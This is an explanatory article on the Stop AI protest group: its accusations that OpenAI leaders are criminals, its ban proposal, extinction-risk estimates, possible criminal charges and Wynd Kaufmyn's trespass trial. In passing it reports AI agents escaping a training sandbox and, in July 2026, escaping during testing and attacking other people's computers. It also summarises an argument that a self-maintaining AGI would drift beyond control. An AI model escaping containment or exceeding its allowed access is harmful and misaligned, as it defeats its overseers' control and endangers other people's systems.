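# Stop AI's case that Sam Altman and other AI lab leaders are criminals

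## What is Stop AI, and what has it accused AI lab leaders of?

Stop AI is a small protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area that wants governments to permanently ban artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and the group's main target, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Stop AI worries most about the next step, an AI that does AI research better than the best human engineers and so could design its own successor, which could design another. The group expects this to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than all of humanity, and thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

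Sam Kirchner, a former electrical technician, and Guido Reichstadter, a jeweler with a long record of climate and abortion-rights protest, founded Stop AI in 2024. They came from PauseAI, which wants a temporary halt to training the most powerful models. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, PauseAI traces the split to its refusal to let the two men break the law. Stop AI had no such rule, and its members blocked the road outside OpenAI in September 2024, then blocked the entrance later that month and again in October. On Saturday, February 22, 2025, they chained the front doors shut and sat down in front of them. The public broadcaster KQED noted that the offices were closed that day.

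The group has never been big. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt repeats a count of four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. In 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired City College teacher, went on trial for the February blockade. About 20 members and one news outlet, Gazetteer SF, came to the press conference beforehand, according to the outlet's report, *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

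Morgan (2026), who met several of the activists for the magazine UnHerd, reports that members elected a new leader in the autumn of 2025, Matthew Hall, known as Yakko. Hall thought that people shut down when they get too scared, and under him the group began to talk about more than extinction. Kirchner disliked the change. In November he stormed out of a planning meeting, came back to ask for the group's money, and hit Hall when Hall refused. The group expelled Kirchner, and he disappeared. KALW's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025) called Hall the interim leader and quoted him asking for "a permanent global ban" on superintelligence.

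Reichstadter's position is less clear, which matters because he made some of the sharpest accusations. Morgan writes that he left in August 2025 amid internal disputes and has since acted independently. Yet Stop AI's event page for a November 2025 press conference listed him among "three members of the group" facing charges. When Kaufmyn's trial opened, Gazetteer SF described him as "currently affiliated", and he spoke at the group's press conference that day. He probably gave up his role in the organization but kept attending its events. His statements from August 2025 onward are best read as those of a founder and ally, not a spokesman.

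### The accusations in order

Kirchner, a founder of Stop AI, called for the prosecution on October 14, 2024, in "Go to Jail to Stop AI", an episode of *For Humanity*, a podcast about the risk of extinction from AI. He said he wanted to find an aggressive prosecutor who would charge OpenAI's executives with "attempted murder of eight billion people". He meant it literally, but he also gave a more practical motive: "What I want to do is get on the news." He did not present the idea as the group's policy, and there are no reports that he took it to a prosecutor.

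The quotation survives only because a critic, Weiss-Blatt, had downloaded the video of the podcast. The podcast's promotional tweet quoting it has been deleted, and the host, John Sherman, took down the whole episode after Kirchner disappeared. Weiss-Blatt is not neutral. She writes a newsletter called AI Panic, and someone posting from Stop AI's account has sworn at her by name. But there is little reason to think she invented the podcast line, because her material matches other copies where they exist. Her wording of the group's November 2025 statement about attempted murder matches what the news site Futurism printed, and a remark by Kirchner that she found in a press release also appears on Stop AI's own event page.

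Reichstadter went further that same month when, promoting the October blockade on Twitter, he wrote of OpenAI, "These people want to see you dead." This quotation also comes from Weiss-Blatt's article. Taken literally, it is the harshest charge anyone in the group has made, because it accuses OpenAI's staff of wanting to kill people, while most of the other statements accuse them only of indifference to the danger. It is also hard to reconcile with his post a few weeks earlier about shooting AGI developers, which called their actions "venal and reckless", since reckless people do not usually want the harm they risk. Both posts were his own statements, not announcements by the group.

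By early 2025 Stop AI was using "murderer" as a somewhat general insult. In February a Stop AI protester climbed on stage at a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose donors fund much of AI safety research, and called Neil Buddy Shah a "fucking murderer", according to Transformer, which did not name the protester. Shah chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the AI company Anthropic. Weiss-Blatt reports, without giving a date, that the group's official account also called Oliver Habryka a "pro-extinction murderer". Habryka runs LessWrong, an online forum where people have argued about the dangers of AI for years. He does not head an AI lab, so it's hard to read the word here as a considered legal claim.

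The founders were more careful at the February 22 blockade. Kirchner told the crowd through a bullhorn that OpenAI should not exist if it was trying to build "something that they admit could kill us all". Before chaining the door handles, Reichstadter said that what went on inside was "not a legitimate business" and claimed a right to take nonviolent action against an imminent threat. A KQED reporter was there, so these quotations do not depend on anyone's archive.

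Stop AI (2025) made its first accusation as a group in a press release on April 16, which said OpenAI was "knowingly risking everyone's lives" and demanded that governments shut the company down and ban AGI permanently. To support the word "knowingly," it relied largely on statements by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who has spoken of AI ending the world. This accusation differs from Kirchner's claim of attempted murder, which requires intent to kill. Someone who knows of a danger to others and goes ahead anyway may be guilty of recklessness, even without wanting anyone dead. In criminal law, recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

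The April release also contained a complaint against Altman personally. He has proposed paying everyone a basic income out of what AGI produces, and Stop AI predicted that he would keep the money for himself and that people would starve. It offered no evidence about his plans for the money, only an old remark of his about great companies arising on the way to the end of the world. The release that Stop AI (2025) put out on July 24 repeats most of the April text, including, word for word, the sentence about knowingly risking everyone's lives. It adds Derek Allen as a third co-founder and drops the complaint about basic income. The July release is the best evidence of what Stop AI as an organization accused OpenAI of in the middle of 2025.

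In September Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. He ended it after 30 days with a post accusing corrupt and inept governments of protecting a "malignant conspiracy against the safety and security of the human race". In law, a conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, but he did not name the crime or the conspirators. Morgan said Reichstadter had left Stop AI a month before the strike began.

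Stop AI itself adopted the language of murder in November 2025. An investigator from the public defender's office had just walked on stage at a San Francisco theater to serve Altman with a subpoena for the protesters' trial, and Stop AI claimed credit on social media. Landymore's *Sam Altman Gets Served Subpoena Live Onstage* quotes a statement in which the group said that all its nonviolent actions had been an attempt to slow OpenAI down in its "attempted murder of everyone and every living thing on Earth". The group was now officially using Kirchner's phrase from the podcast a year earlier, and had extended it to animals and plants.

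The statement names OpenAI but no individual, and it contains no call for charges. Its purpose was to defend Stop AI's members, who were facing a jury. If OpenAI is trying to kill everybody, then chaining its doors looks like a rescue. Stop AI quoted Kirchner making a similar argument on the event page for the November 21 press conference. He said the members had a "legal and moral obligation" to stop OpenAI, and that letting it build superintelligence was equivalent to allowing the murder of the people he loved and everyone else. His argument has some official standing because the group published it. Kirchner did not get to say it at the courthouse because he went missing on the morning of the press conference.

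Reichstadter has made the most direct accusation against Altman by name. KQED reported on December 5, 2025 that he had credited the blockades with getting Altman subpoenaed to testify to the fact that Altman is "consciously endangering the existence of humanity". At the November press conference, he had blamed "the reckless actions of these companies" for pushing people toward the edge of a cliff. These phrases are closer to reckless endangerment, the offence in some US states of recklessly putting others in danger of death or serious injury, than to attempted murder. Reichstadter was awaiting trial alongside Kaufmyn when he spoke to reporters.

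Stop AI's tone toward the people it had accused changed quickly after Kirchner disappeared. At the group's last public event of 2025, a vigil at San Francisco City Hall, a speaker asked for protection for every human life, including the lives of people who work at AI companies, and called those lives "sacred and important too". The vigil took place within two months of the statement about attempted murder, which Stop AI does not appear to have withdrawn.

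Harsh language returned with the trial, much of it from individuals. David Krueger, an AI researcher and a guest at the opening press conference, told the crowd that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". Stop AI's press coordinator told Gazetteer SF that Krueger's nonprofit, Evitable, is loosely affiliated with the group.

Kaufmyn did much of the talking after that. A jury convicted her in June 2026. In August, on her way to serve a 14-day sentence, she said that she was "not the one that should be in jail", according to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026). The remark clearly implies that someone else should be, though she did not say who, or for which crime. In the same period she called the conduct of AI company heads "unconscionable and reprehensible". Her jail remark is the closest a leading member has come to calling for imprisonment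 since Kirchner's podcast appearance.

She explained her position more fully from San Francisco County Jail, in an interview for Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*. She said technology executives know that their work puts all of humanity at risk and do it anyway "because they don't care". In her view, they care only about a belief that they will upload their minds and become immortal. She gave no evidence for that motive, and it seems doubtful that a whole class of people shares it. Otherwise, her charge is essentially the same as in the 2025 press releases, that executives know the danger and are indifferent to it. This is in some tension with an accusation of attempted murder, because being indifferent to whether people die is different from trying to kill them.

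### Banners and chants

Stop AI's slogans have been blunt, but they are mostly about what AI will do. Morgan describes a banner reading "AI Will Kill Us All" and a chant of "Stop AI or We're All Gonna Die". The group used almost the same words as the headline of both 2025 press releases. On a page for a protest at OpenAI, Stop AI asked people to come and help say "Close OpenAI!", and Weiss-Blatt records a longer version, "Close OpenAI or We're All Gonna Die!"

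No sign calling Altman a criminal appears in the press coverage, on the group's event pages or in Weiss-Blatt's article. Its absence from the article matters most, because Weiss-Blatt was collecting the group's most extreme language and would have had every reason to include it. Somebody may have carried such a sign without a reporter recording it, but "Altman is a criminal" is not documented as a slogan of the group.

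### Was prosecution ever an official demand?

Stop AI set out what it wanted from governments in the Stop AI Proposal. At least two versions have existed, and they differ on punishment.

Weiss-Blatt quotes from a version that the group later deleted. It called for a permanent ban on artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind all current chatbots, above 10²⁵ FLOPS, with violations "punishable by life in prison". A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step of arithmetic, and a legal limit on how many a developer may use to train a model is called a compute cap. Weiss-Blatt points out that developers have already trained dozens of models above the proposed limit. The heads of the leading labs would therefore have had to give up their main business or risk life in prison.

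A copy saved in September 2025 has the same cap but includes no prison term or other criminal penalty for anyone. In that copy, Stop AI asks governments to shut down all work on general-purpose AI, which it defines as any model at least as capable as GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. It also asks them to destroy existing models, disband the companies devoted to building them, and track computer hardware the way they track supplies for nuclear weapons.

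Moderation doesn't explain why the saved version leaves out prison. The same text also proposes a second cap of 10¹² operations, and compares that to Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The comparison confuses a total with a speed. By the document's own figure, Watson ran at 80 trillion operations a second, so it would have reached the cap in about an eightieth of a second. A cap that low would rule out nearly every neural network of practical use. The group accepted that essential services might fail as a result, because "infrastructure collapse is better than human extinction". It also wanted to destroy all AI-generated content everywhere. The reason for leaving out prison is unknown. Weiss-Blatt gives no date for the version she quotes, so it isn't even certain that the life sentences came first and the group later removed them.

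Even the deleted clause only set a penalty for breaking a law that did not yet exist, and did not call for prosecuting Altman for anything he had done. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a separate group that lobbies lawmakers, made a similar proposal on Democracy Now! in August 2026, when he said that governments should criminalize creating superintelligence, as they do building a nuclear bomb. Someone can hold that view and also think that lab leaders are acting lawfully today. The demand for a new law suggests that the present law doesn't clearly cover the case. Kirchner, by contrast, said on the podcast that he wanted a prosecutor to use the existing law of attempted murder against people already at work.

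That wish never appears as an official demand in the surviving documents. Both press releases, the protest page and the saved Proposal ask governments to close companies and ban a technology. The group's strategy didn't rely much on prosecutions either. The Stop AI Proposal plans to force a ban by bringing 3.5 percent of the population into peaceful protest, a figure it takes from research on how nonviolent movements have toppled governments. The saved version leaves the penalties for breaking a ban to governments, so the group may well have been content to see executives who defied one go to prison.

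By the summer of 2026, Stop AI was shifting its focus further away from the executives. After her sentencing, Kaufmyn told reporters that the group had begun demonstrating outside City Hall because the legislators inside were "the ones that need to stop those companies", according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. She was placing her hopes in Rafael Mandelman, who had attended her divorce party years earlier and was now president of the city's board of supervisors.

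## Why does Stop AI regard building AGI as a crime?

Stop AI has never published its reasoning as a formal argument, but the pieces are all in its Proposal and press releases. Put in order, they run like this:

1. **AGI may kill everyone.** Stop AI wrote in its July 2025 press release that building it "carries a 19% chance of causing human extinction".
2. **The builders know this and say so.** In the Proposal, Stop AI wrote that the companies "themselves admit AGI has a real chance of causing human extinction".
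3. **Nobody can prove it safe.** "There is no way to have experimental evidence" that such a system will stay safe forever, so "it should never be built".
4. **The public has not consented.** The group claims to exercise "the will of the people", citing a 2023 poll in which 63% of Americans wanted regulators to actively prevent superintelligence.
5. **Governments have failed to act.** The Proposal calls the US government "tyrannical because they refuse to protect us against the harms of AI".
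6. **So the builders are committing a grave wrong, and others may resist them.** OpenAI is "knowingly risking everyone's lives", and Kirchner said in November 2025 that Stop AI's members had a "legal and moral obligation" to stop it.

"Crime" here means a grave moral wrong, whatever the statute book says about it.

The premise about consent is stronger than the poll behind it, because gambling with a stranger's life isn't excused even if most other people don't mind. Remmelt Ellen, an organizer with the group, wrote in 2024 that he didn't expect most Americans to feel strongly yet, since answering a poll takes little commitment.

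Altman partly agrees with his accusers about government inaction. He told Congress in May 2023 that there was not enough regulation, according to *Sam Altman and other technologists warn* (Bove, 2023). Still, "tyrannical" is an odd description of a government accused of doing too little.

### Where the 19% comes from

Stop AI attributes its 19% to 2,778 published AI researchers. The survey is real, but Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, put the question behind that number to only some of them. They used three wordings, and no participant saw more than one. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the time limit:

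| Wording | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Caused by human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

Stop AI took the highest mean of the three, attributed it to four times as many people as had answered, and left out disempowerment. That omission matters to an accusation of murder because people who were permanently disempowered might still be alive. The choice of the mean also matters because a minority of very high answers pulls it up, while half of those 661 researchers gave 10% or less.

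In the table, people asked about loss of control gave a median twice as high as people asked about all the ways AI advances could ruin humanity, even though one of those ways can't be likelier than all of them combined. Grace and colleagues warn that wording strongly affects answers like these, and that AI researchers have no known special skill at forecasting. Only 15% of the people they contacted took part.

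Even so, the danger is not small. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. Those answers date from 2023, and some people close to the labs now give higher figures. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, reports that in November 2026 Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year misaligned AI will have left people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. Stop AI's first premise is only that AGI *may* kill everyone, so it clearly still holds after the correction.

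### The claim of a risk above 99%

In an October 2024 press release, Stop AI went much further and put the risk of extinction above 99%. It reasoned that nobody can prove, by experiment or mathematics, that an AGI won't eventually want something fatal to humans. But the lack of proof doesn't show that the risk is that high, just as being unable to prove that a bridge will stand forever doesn't show that it is about to fall.

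Ellen conceded on the Effective Altruism Forum that his colleague had made a leap in reasoning. He argued at greater length that an AGI that maintained itself would keep changing its own code and hardware while acting on a world too complicated for it to model fully. Some of its effects would do damage that its control systems could not detect, and so could not correct. These failures would continue at an unknown rate until they eventually made the planet unlivable for people.

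He also expected a kind of natural selection among the machine's parts, in which parts that reshaped their surroundings to suit machines would spread. Those surroundings could be deadly to people, because hardware tolerates temperatures and chemicals that humans can't survive. On this view, the AGI's goals would not change the outcome.

The figure depends on unlimited time. Suppose, for illustration, that an AGI had a constant 1% chance each year of wiping people out. Humanity's chance of surviving *n* years would be 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 1% in year 459. But if the yearly risk started at 1% and halved every year as someone fixed the faults, the total risk would never reach 2%. So Ellen needs to show that the yearly risk won't shrink fast enough.

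Critics on LessWrong disputed that step. One argued that a capable AI would work to make itself more reliable, so most of the danger would fall in a short period after it became powerful. The critic added that the AI could split into several independent agents, so that if one went wrong, the others could contain it. Ellen answered that there are fundamental limits to how far such a system can control its own effects, and that a society of machines would lack the shared human needs that hold a democracy together.

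Another commenter said that failures in semiconductor factories do not pile up until everyone inside is dead, because people and machines notice and correct errors. Ellen replied that the factories depend on a human economy for workers, parts and power, which stops them from becoming too dangerous to people. An AGI that could provide all of these for itself would not depend on people in this way. This is a good reason to trust an AGI less than a factory, but it doesn't show that the AGI's failures would never taper off. The same commenter thought that designers could change which systems thrive, and that evolutionary arguments go wrong too often to support 99% confidence in anything. Ellen said a researcher he worked with was building a mathematical model of the problem with Anders Sandberg, but they had not finished it.

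A few experts hold views this extreme. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun's view that the risk is effectively zero. But critics on both forums warned that the figure would alienate even people worried about AI, and the July 2025 press release does not repeat it. The figure also gives little support to an accusation of murder, because a catastrophe that takes centuries to arrive would kill nobody alive today.

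### What has Altman admitted?

Stop AI relies on two remarks by Altman to show that the people building AGI know the danger. He made the "lights out for all of us" remark on January 12, 2023, at a venture-capital event in San Francisco, Fortune reported. Describing the best and worst cases for AI, he said the good case was so good that you sound crazy talking about it, and the bad case was lights out. According to the longer extract in the newsletter Smoking Robot, he added that in the short term he worried more about "an accidental misuse case". He also called for much more work on safety. Stop AI quotes him fairly here, since its press release says he was describing the worst case.

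The other remark is much weaker evidence. In an on-stage interview at an Airbnb conference in 2015, Altman said that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He was then running Y Combinator, which funds startups, and OpenAI did not yet exist. Fortune (2023) described the line as "at least partially in jest", and Ellen himself has called it a joke. Altman also said in the interview that if he were President Obama he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, according to Galef's *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (2015). Stop AI mentions neither the date nor the setting, and introduces Altman as the head of OpenAI. Its footnote for the quotation links to the survey of AI researchers, apparently by mistake.

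Someone who sincerely warns about the worst case admits that he thinks it could happen, but not that it is likely or that he is willing to let it happen. Someone who jokes about it admits even less, because people joke about things they don't believe as well as things they do.

Stop AI has better evidence available than either remark. In May 2023 Altman signed a one-sentence public statement, clearly meant seriously, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

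Altman made similar statements in 2026. In July he said that AI probably won't kill everyone, but he would not rule it out or give a probability (TMZ, *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity*, 2026). In September he said that no gamble with humanity is acceptable and that he would pause or stop development if he had to (Shontell, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, 2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that even a perfectly aligned system, one that pursues the goals its makers intended, "may also be beyond our control".

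So Altman knows about the danger. It is much more doubtful that he is indifferent to it, as Kaufmyn, speaking from jail, said technology executives are. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), and that the pause had "a real competitive cost". But someone can care about a danger and still take too much risk. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic that month, wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

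### Eighty million expected deaths

The moral argument doesn't need 99%, or even 19%. Suppose that building AGI carries a 1% risk of killing all eight billion people on Earth:

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000 expected deaths

"Expected" here means an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. If nobody dies in 99 cases out of 100 and everybody dies in the other, the average is about as many deaths as in the Second World War. Even a risk of one in 100,000 would mean 80,000 expected deaths. A company that imposed such a risk on people who had never agreed to it, without a very good reason, would be doing something terrible, even if nobody was harmed.

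But the expected number of deaths doesn't show what the company is trying to do. Imagine two builders who each create a 1% risk of extinction. One hopes to cure diseases and would be horrified if anybody died. The other wants everyone dead and has found a method that works one time in a hundred. The expected deaths are identical, but only the second builder is trying to kill people, since only he would have failed if humanity survived. In everything he has said publicly, Altman resembles the first builder.

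This is a serious objection to calling AGI development attempted murder, but a weak one to calling it wrong. Even moral traditions that emphasize intention require a person who foresees a possible harm to have a good enough reason for risking it. Stop AI does not need to prove that lab leaders intend harm to defend the accusation that they are knowingly risking everyone's lives.

### Do the builders have a good enough reason?

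AI's potential benefits are one possible reason to take the risk. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, compare AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America. Calculating expected deaths can also support their case. A 99% chance of saving 100 million lives would mean 99 million expected lives saved, more than the 80 million expected deaths in the example. Stop AI replies that it makes no sense to build AGI for the benefits without proof that it will stay safe. A better reply is that the people at risk had no choice about taking it. People could also improve the wiring after electricity killed someone, but nobody would be left to learn from extinction. Still, refusing to build AGI harms sick people if it would have cured them, and Stop AI says little about them.

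Developers can also argue that someone will build AGI anyway, so it is better for a careful developer to do it. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who has also warned of extinction, declined to sign a 2023 letter calling for a pause because "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't". If a careful developer replaces a careless one and cuts the extinction risk from 2% to 1%, it prevents 80 million expected deaths. But if it joins the race without replacing anyone, and the extra competition raises the total risk from 1% to 1.5%, it adds 40 million expected deaths. Every lab can believe it is the careful one, but they can't all be right. Stop AI's answer on China is thin. It plans to win in the US first and then help the Chinese and Russian people resist their governments peacefully, having "faith that they will want what we want".

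Stop AI overreaches most in demanding proof of permanent safety. No experiment can show that a new vaccine or crop will be harmless forever, so the same rule would forbid many things that people are right to want. The group can fairly say that extinction is a special case because it allows no second attempt, but that supports a very strict limit on the risk rather than a demand for certainty. Ellen suggested such a limit himself, writing that developers should at least be able to guarantee a long-term risk below some tiny threshold.

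Altman now accepts part of this. He says in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible case that it is safe. He and Stop AI therefore agree that builders have to show their work is safe, but disagree about how much they have to show. They may also disagree about who should judge it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI's November proposal for limits on superintelligence does not specify who would check that labs were following the rules.

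## Would the accusation stand up in a criminal court?

A prosecutor who took up Stop AI's accusation would have to choose an offence and prove every element of it beyond a reasonable doubt. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so the first law to consider is California's.

### Attempted murder

Kirchner wanted a charge of attempted murder. Under California's standard jury instruction for that crime, CALCRIM 600, prosecutors must prove that the defendant took at least one direct but ineffective step toward killing someone, and that he intended to kill.

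The charge fails on intent. California courts hold that a person intends to kill if he wants somebody to die, or knows to a substantial certainty that his act will kill. There is no evidence that Altman wants people dead. On knowledge, the jury would have to decide what he himself believes. Stop AI once put the risk of extinction above 99%, and someone who believed that figure and kept building might well have the required knowledge, but Altman has said that AI probably won't kill everyone. If he privately thinks the risk is 20%, he is taking an appalling gamble, but he does not know to a substantial certainty that anyone will die.

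The California Supreme Court dealt with a similar gap in *People v. Canizales* (2019), a case about a gang shooting at a block party. Prosecutors had argued that the gunman, in firing at one rival, also meant to kill another man standing in the "kill zone" around that rival. The court ruled that jurors may draw that conclusion only if the sole reasonable inference is that the attacker meant to kill everyone in the zone to be sure of killing his target. Consciously disregarding the danger to people nearby is not enough. Training an AI model is weaker evidence of an intent to kill than firing a gun toward a group of people, so it wouldn't meet this standard either.

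The law is stricter once somebody has died. In California, a drunk driver who kills a pedestrian can be guilty of murder without having meant to hurt anyone, if he knew he was endangering life and didn't care. If he hits nobody, he has not attempted murder. In principle, then, a lab leader could face a murder charge if an AI killed people, but not an attempted murder charge for having risked it. A murder charge would be impossible after human extinction, though, because nobody would be left alive.

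### Reckless endangerment

Many states make reckless endangerment a crime. Under section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code, a template that many legislatures have borrowed from, it is a misdemeanor to recklessly do something that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". Prosecutors don't have to prove an intent to kill, or that anyone got hurt, so a reckless driver who gets home without hitting anyone can still be guilty. This definition is very close to what Stop AI said in its press releases.

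California has no general offence of this kind. Its legislature has instead criminalised specific dangerous acts, such as endangering a child, driving recklessly or firing a gun with gross negligence. It has also made it a crime for companies and managers to fail to warn regulators and employees about a serious concealed danger in a product or business practice. But Altman's public warnings about extinction would help his defence under that statute.

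New York does have an offense of reckless endangerment, in two degrees. Section 120.25 of its Penal Law makes it a felony to recklessly create "a grave risk of death to another person" in circumstances showing "a depraved indifference to human life". The lesser degree, a misdemeanor, requires only a substantial risk of serious injury. In *People v. Feingold* (2006), a man had tried to kill himself by filling his apartment with gas, and the explosion wrecked his neighbors' homes. New York's highest court reduced his felony conviction to the misdemeanor because the trial judge had found him reckless but not depravedly indifferent. The head of a company that employs safety researchers could more easily argue that they were not depravedly indifferent.

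So the misdemeanor is the better fit, assuming that a New York prosecutor could tie the conduct to New York. The defence could still contest much of this, starting with whether anybody is in danger yet. A prosecutor would need to show that something specific, such as a training run, put people at risk. Altman's lawyers would reply that the run produced a model that killed nobody, and that any danger of extinction depends on systems OpenAI has not built. Stop AI could answer that a model may escape before anyone decides to release it. OpenAI's agents did escape during testing in July 2026, but they attacked only other people's computers.

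No statute gives a percentage for a "substantial" risk. A 5% chance of killing everyone would be outrageous in any other industry, and prosecutors would have to prove only that the risk was real and large, not that extinction was likely. But they would have to prove it beyond a reasonable doubt, and expert witnesses' estimates of the risk run from almost zero to 99%.

Causation would be less of an obstacle than it looks, because prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that anyone had died. Altman couldn't excuse himself by saying that rivals would build AGI if he stopped, just as a man racing another driver down a busy street can't excuse the danger to pedestrians by blaming the other driver. He would do better to dispute his own role. Engineers train the models, so prosecutors would need evidence that he personally ordered or approved the dangerous work while aware of the risk.

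The prosecution would most likely fail on justification. Recklessness covers only unjustifiable risks, and under the Model Penal Code the defendant must also have grossly departed from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation. A surgeon may perform an operation that kills one patient in five if all of them would die without it. Altman's lawyers would describe the diseases AI might cure, and point out that the government knows what the labs are doing and has let them continue. A jury would hesitate to call conduct the government has tolerated a gross departure from lawful behavior, even though that tolerance doesn't make the risk acceptable. Stop AI's best reply is that the public, unlike the surgeon's patients, never agreed to the risk.

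### Risking catastrophe

Section 220.2 of the Model Penal Code also makes it a misdemeanor to recklessly create "a risk of catastrophe" by using fire, explosives or other dangerous means. Pennsylvania adopted the offence as section 3302 of its crimes code and made it a felony, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

Pennsylvania prosecutors have charged businessmen with risking catastrophe. In 2000 a pier in Philadelphia collapsed with a nightclub on it, killing three women, and prosecutors alleged that the men responsible for the pier had kept it open despite warnings. Lower courts threw out the charge, but the state's supreme court reinstated it in *Commonwealth v. Karetny* (2005). Those warnings were about a single, visibly failing pier, whose danger is much easier to prove than that of a future AI.

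It is unclear whether an AI model counts as a dangerous means. The Pennsylvania list includes floods, collapsing buildings, poison gas and radioactive material, and ends with "any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage". Read literally, those last words cover an AI that could kill everyone. But judges often read a catch-all phrase in light of the examples before it, and these examples are all physical. The charge also requires recklessness, so the argument over justification would come up again.

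### The necessity defence

Nobody has brought any of these charges against a lab leader. Stop AI's argument reached a courtroom only because prosecutors charged the group's own members, who hoped to turn the case around. On an event page for a trial date in January 2025, over the 2024 blockades, Stop AI announced that it would plead necessity, "because OpenAI is building something that could kill everyone". The necessity defence excuses breaking a law to prevent a greater and imminent harm. Under CALCRIM 3403, defendants must prove that all of the following are more likely true than not:

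1. They acted in an emergency, to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to themselves or someone else.
2. They had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Their acts did not create a greater danger than the one they were avoiding.
4. They actually believed that the acts were necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person would have believed it too.
6. They did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

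Stop AI's members could probably have proved their sincerity, and chaining a door is plainly less dangerous than extinction. An emergency would have been harder to prove. Kaufmyn told reporters before the trial that she saw a credible risk of human extinction "within the next one to three years", according to KQED. Even that would leave time to lobby, sue and vote. The blockade also doesn't seem to have been necessary to prevent anything, since the offices were closed that Saturday and police could cut the chain.

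This defence is particularly hard for protesters to use. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), about 30 people had gone into a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, chanted against American spending in El Salvador and splashed fake blood around. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled that necessity never excuses "indirect" civil disobedience, in which people break a law other than the one they object to. The judges reasoned that such protests seldom stop the harm by themselves, and that people can always petition Congress. They also refused to count a lawful government policy as a harm.

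The ruling doesn't bind California's state courts. Stop AI's case also differs in an important way, because the activists believed that the danger was being created inside the building they blocked, whereas the tax office was not itself fighting the war in El Salvador. If they had shut down a training run for a month, they could have argued that they were preventing the harm directly, but their actions on February 22, 2025, mostly drew attention to it.

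### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026), OpenAI called 911 after the protesters chained and padlocked the doors. Police officers told the protesters that they were on private property but could continue on the public sidewalk a few feet away. They refused, so the officers cited them and cut the chain.

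KQED reported that the defendants admitted blocking OpenAI and wanted a trial for the publicity. Stop AI predicted that, for the first time in history, a jury of ordinary people would be asked about the threat of extinction. To help make that case, the defence had subpoenaed Altman onstage in November 2025. His lawyers asked the court to quash the subpoena. On November 21 Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to the trial judge, and in December the court quashed it. When her trial opened, Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that she hoped to reissue the subpoena if the judge allowed the necessity defence. There is no report that Altman testified.

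The court had moved the trial from December 5 to January 29, and it began later still. Of the three original defendants, only Kaufmyn stood trial. Kirchner had missed a hearing, and his whereabouts were unknown. Police arrested Reichstadter outside OpenAI again on December 4 for allegedly violating an order to stay away, and he was in jail without bond the next day. He was out by the time Kaufmyn's trial opened, but no outcome has been reported for his charges.

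It is unclear whether the jury was allowed to consider the necessity defence. Neither Gazetteer SF nor the District Attorney reported a ruling on it. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified as an expert witness, which suggests that the judge allowed at least some evidence about the danger. According to ynet's *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026), an Israeli news report, the jury was not persuaded that the fear justified breaking the law. The jurors may have considered the defence and rejected it, or the journalist may have been interpreting the guilty verdict.

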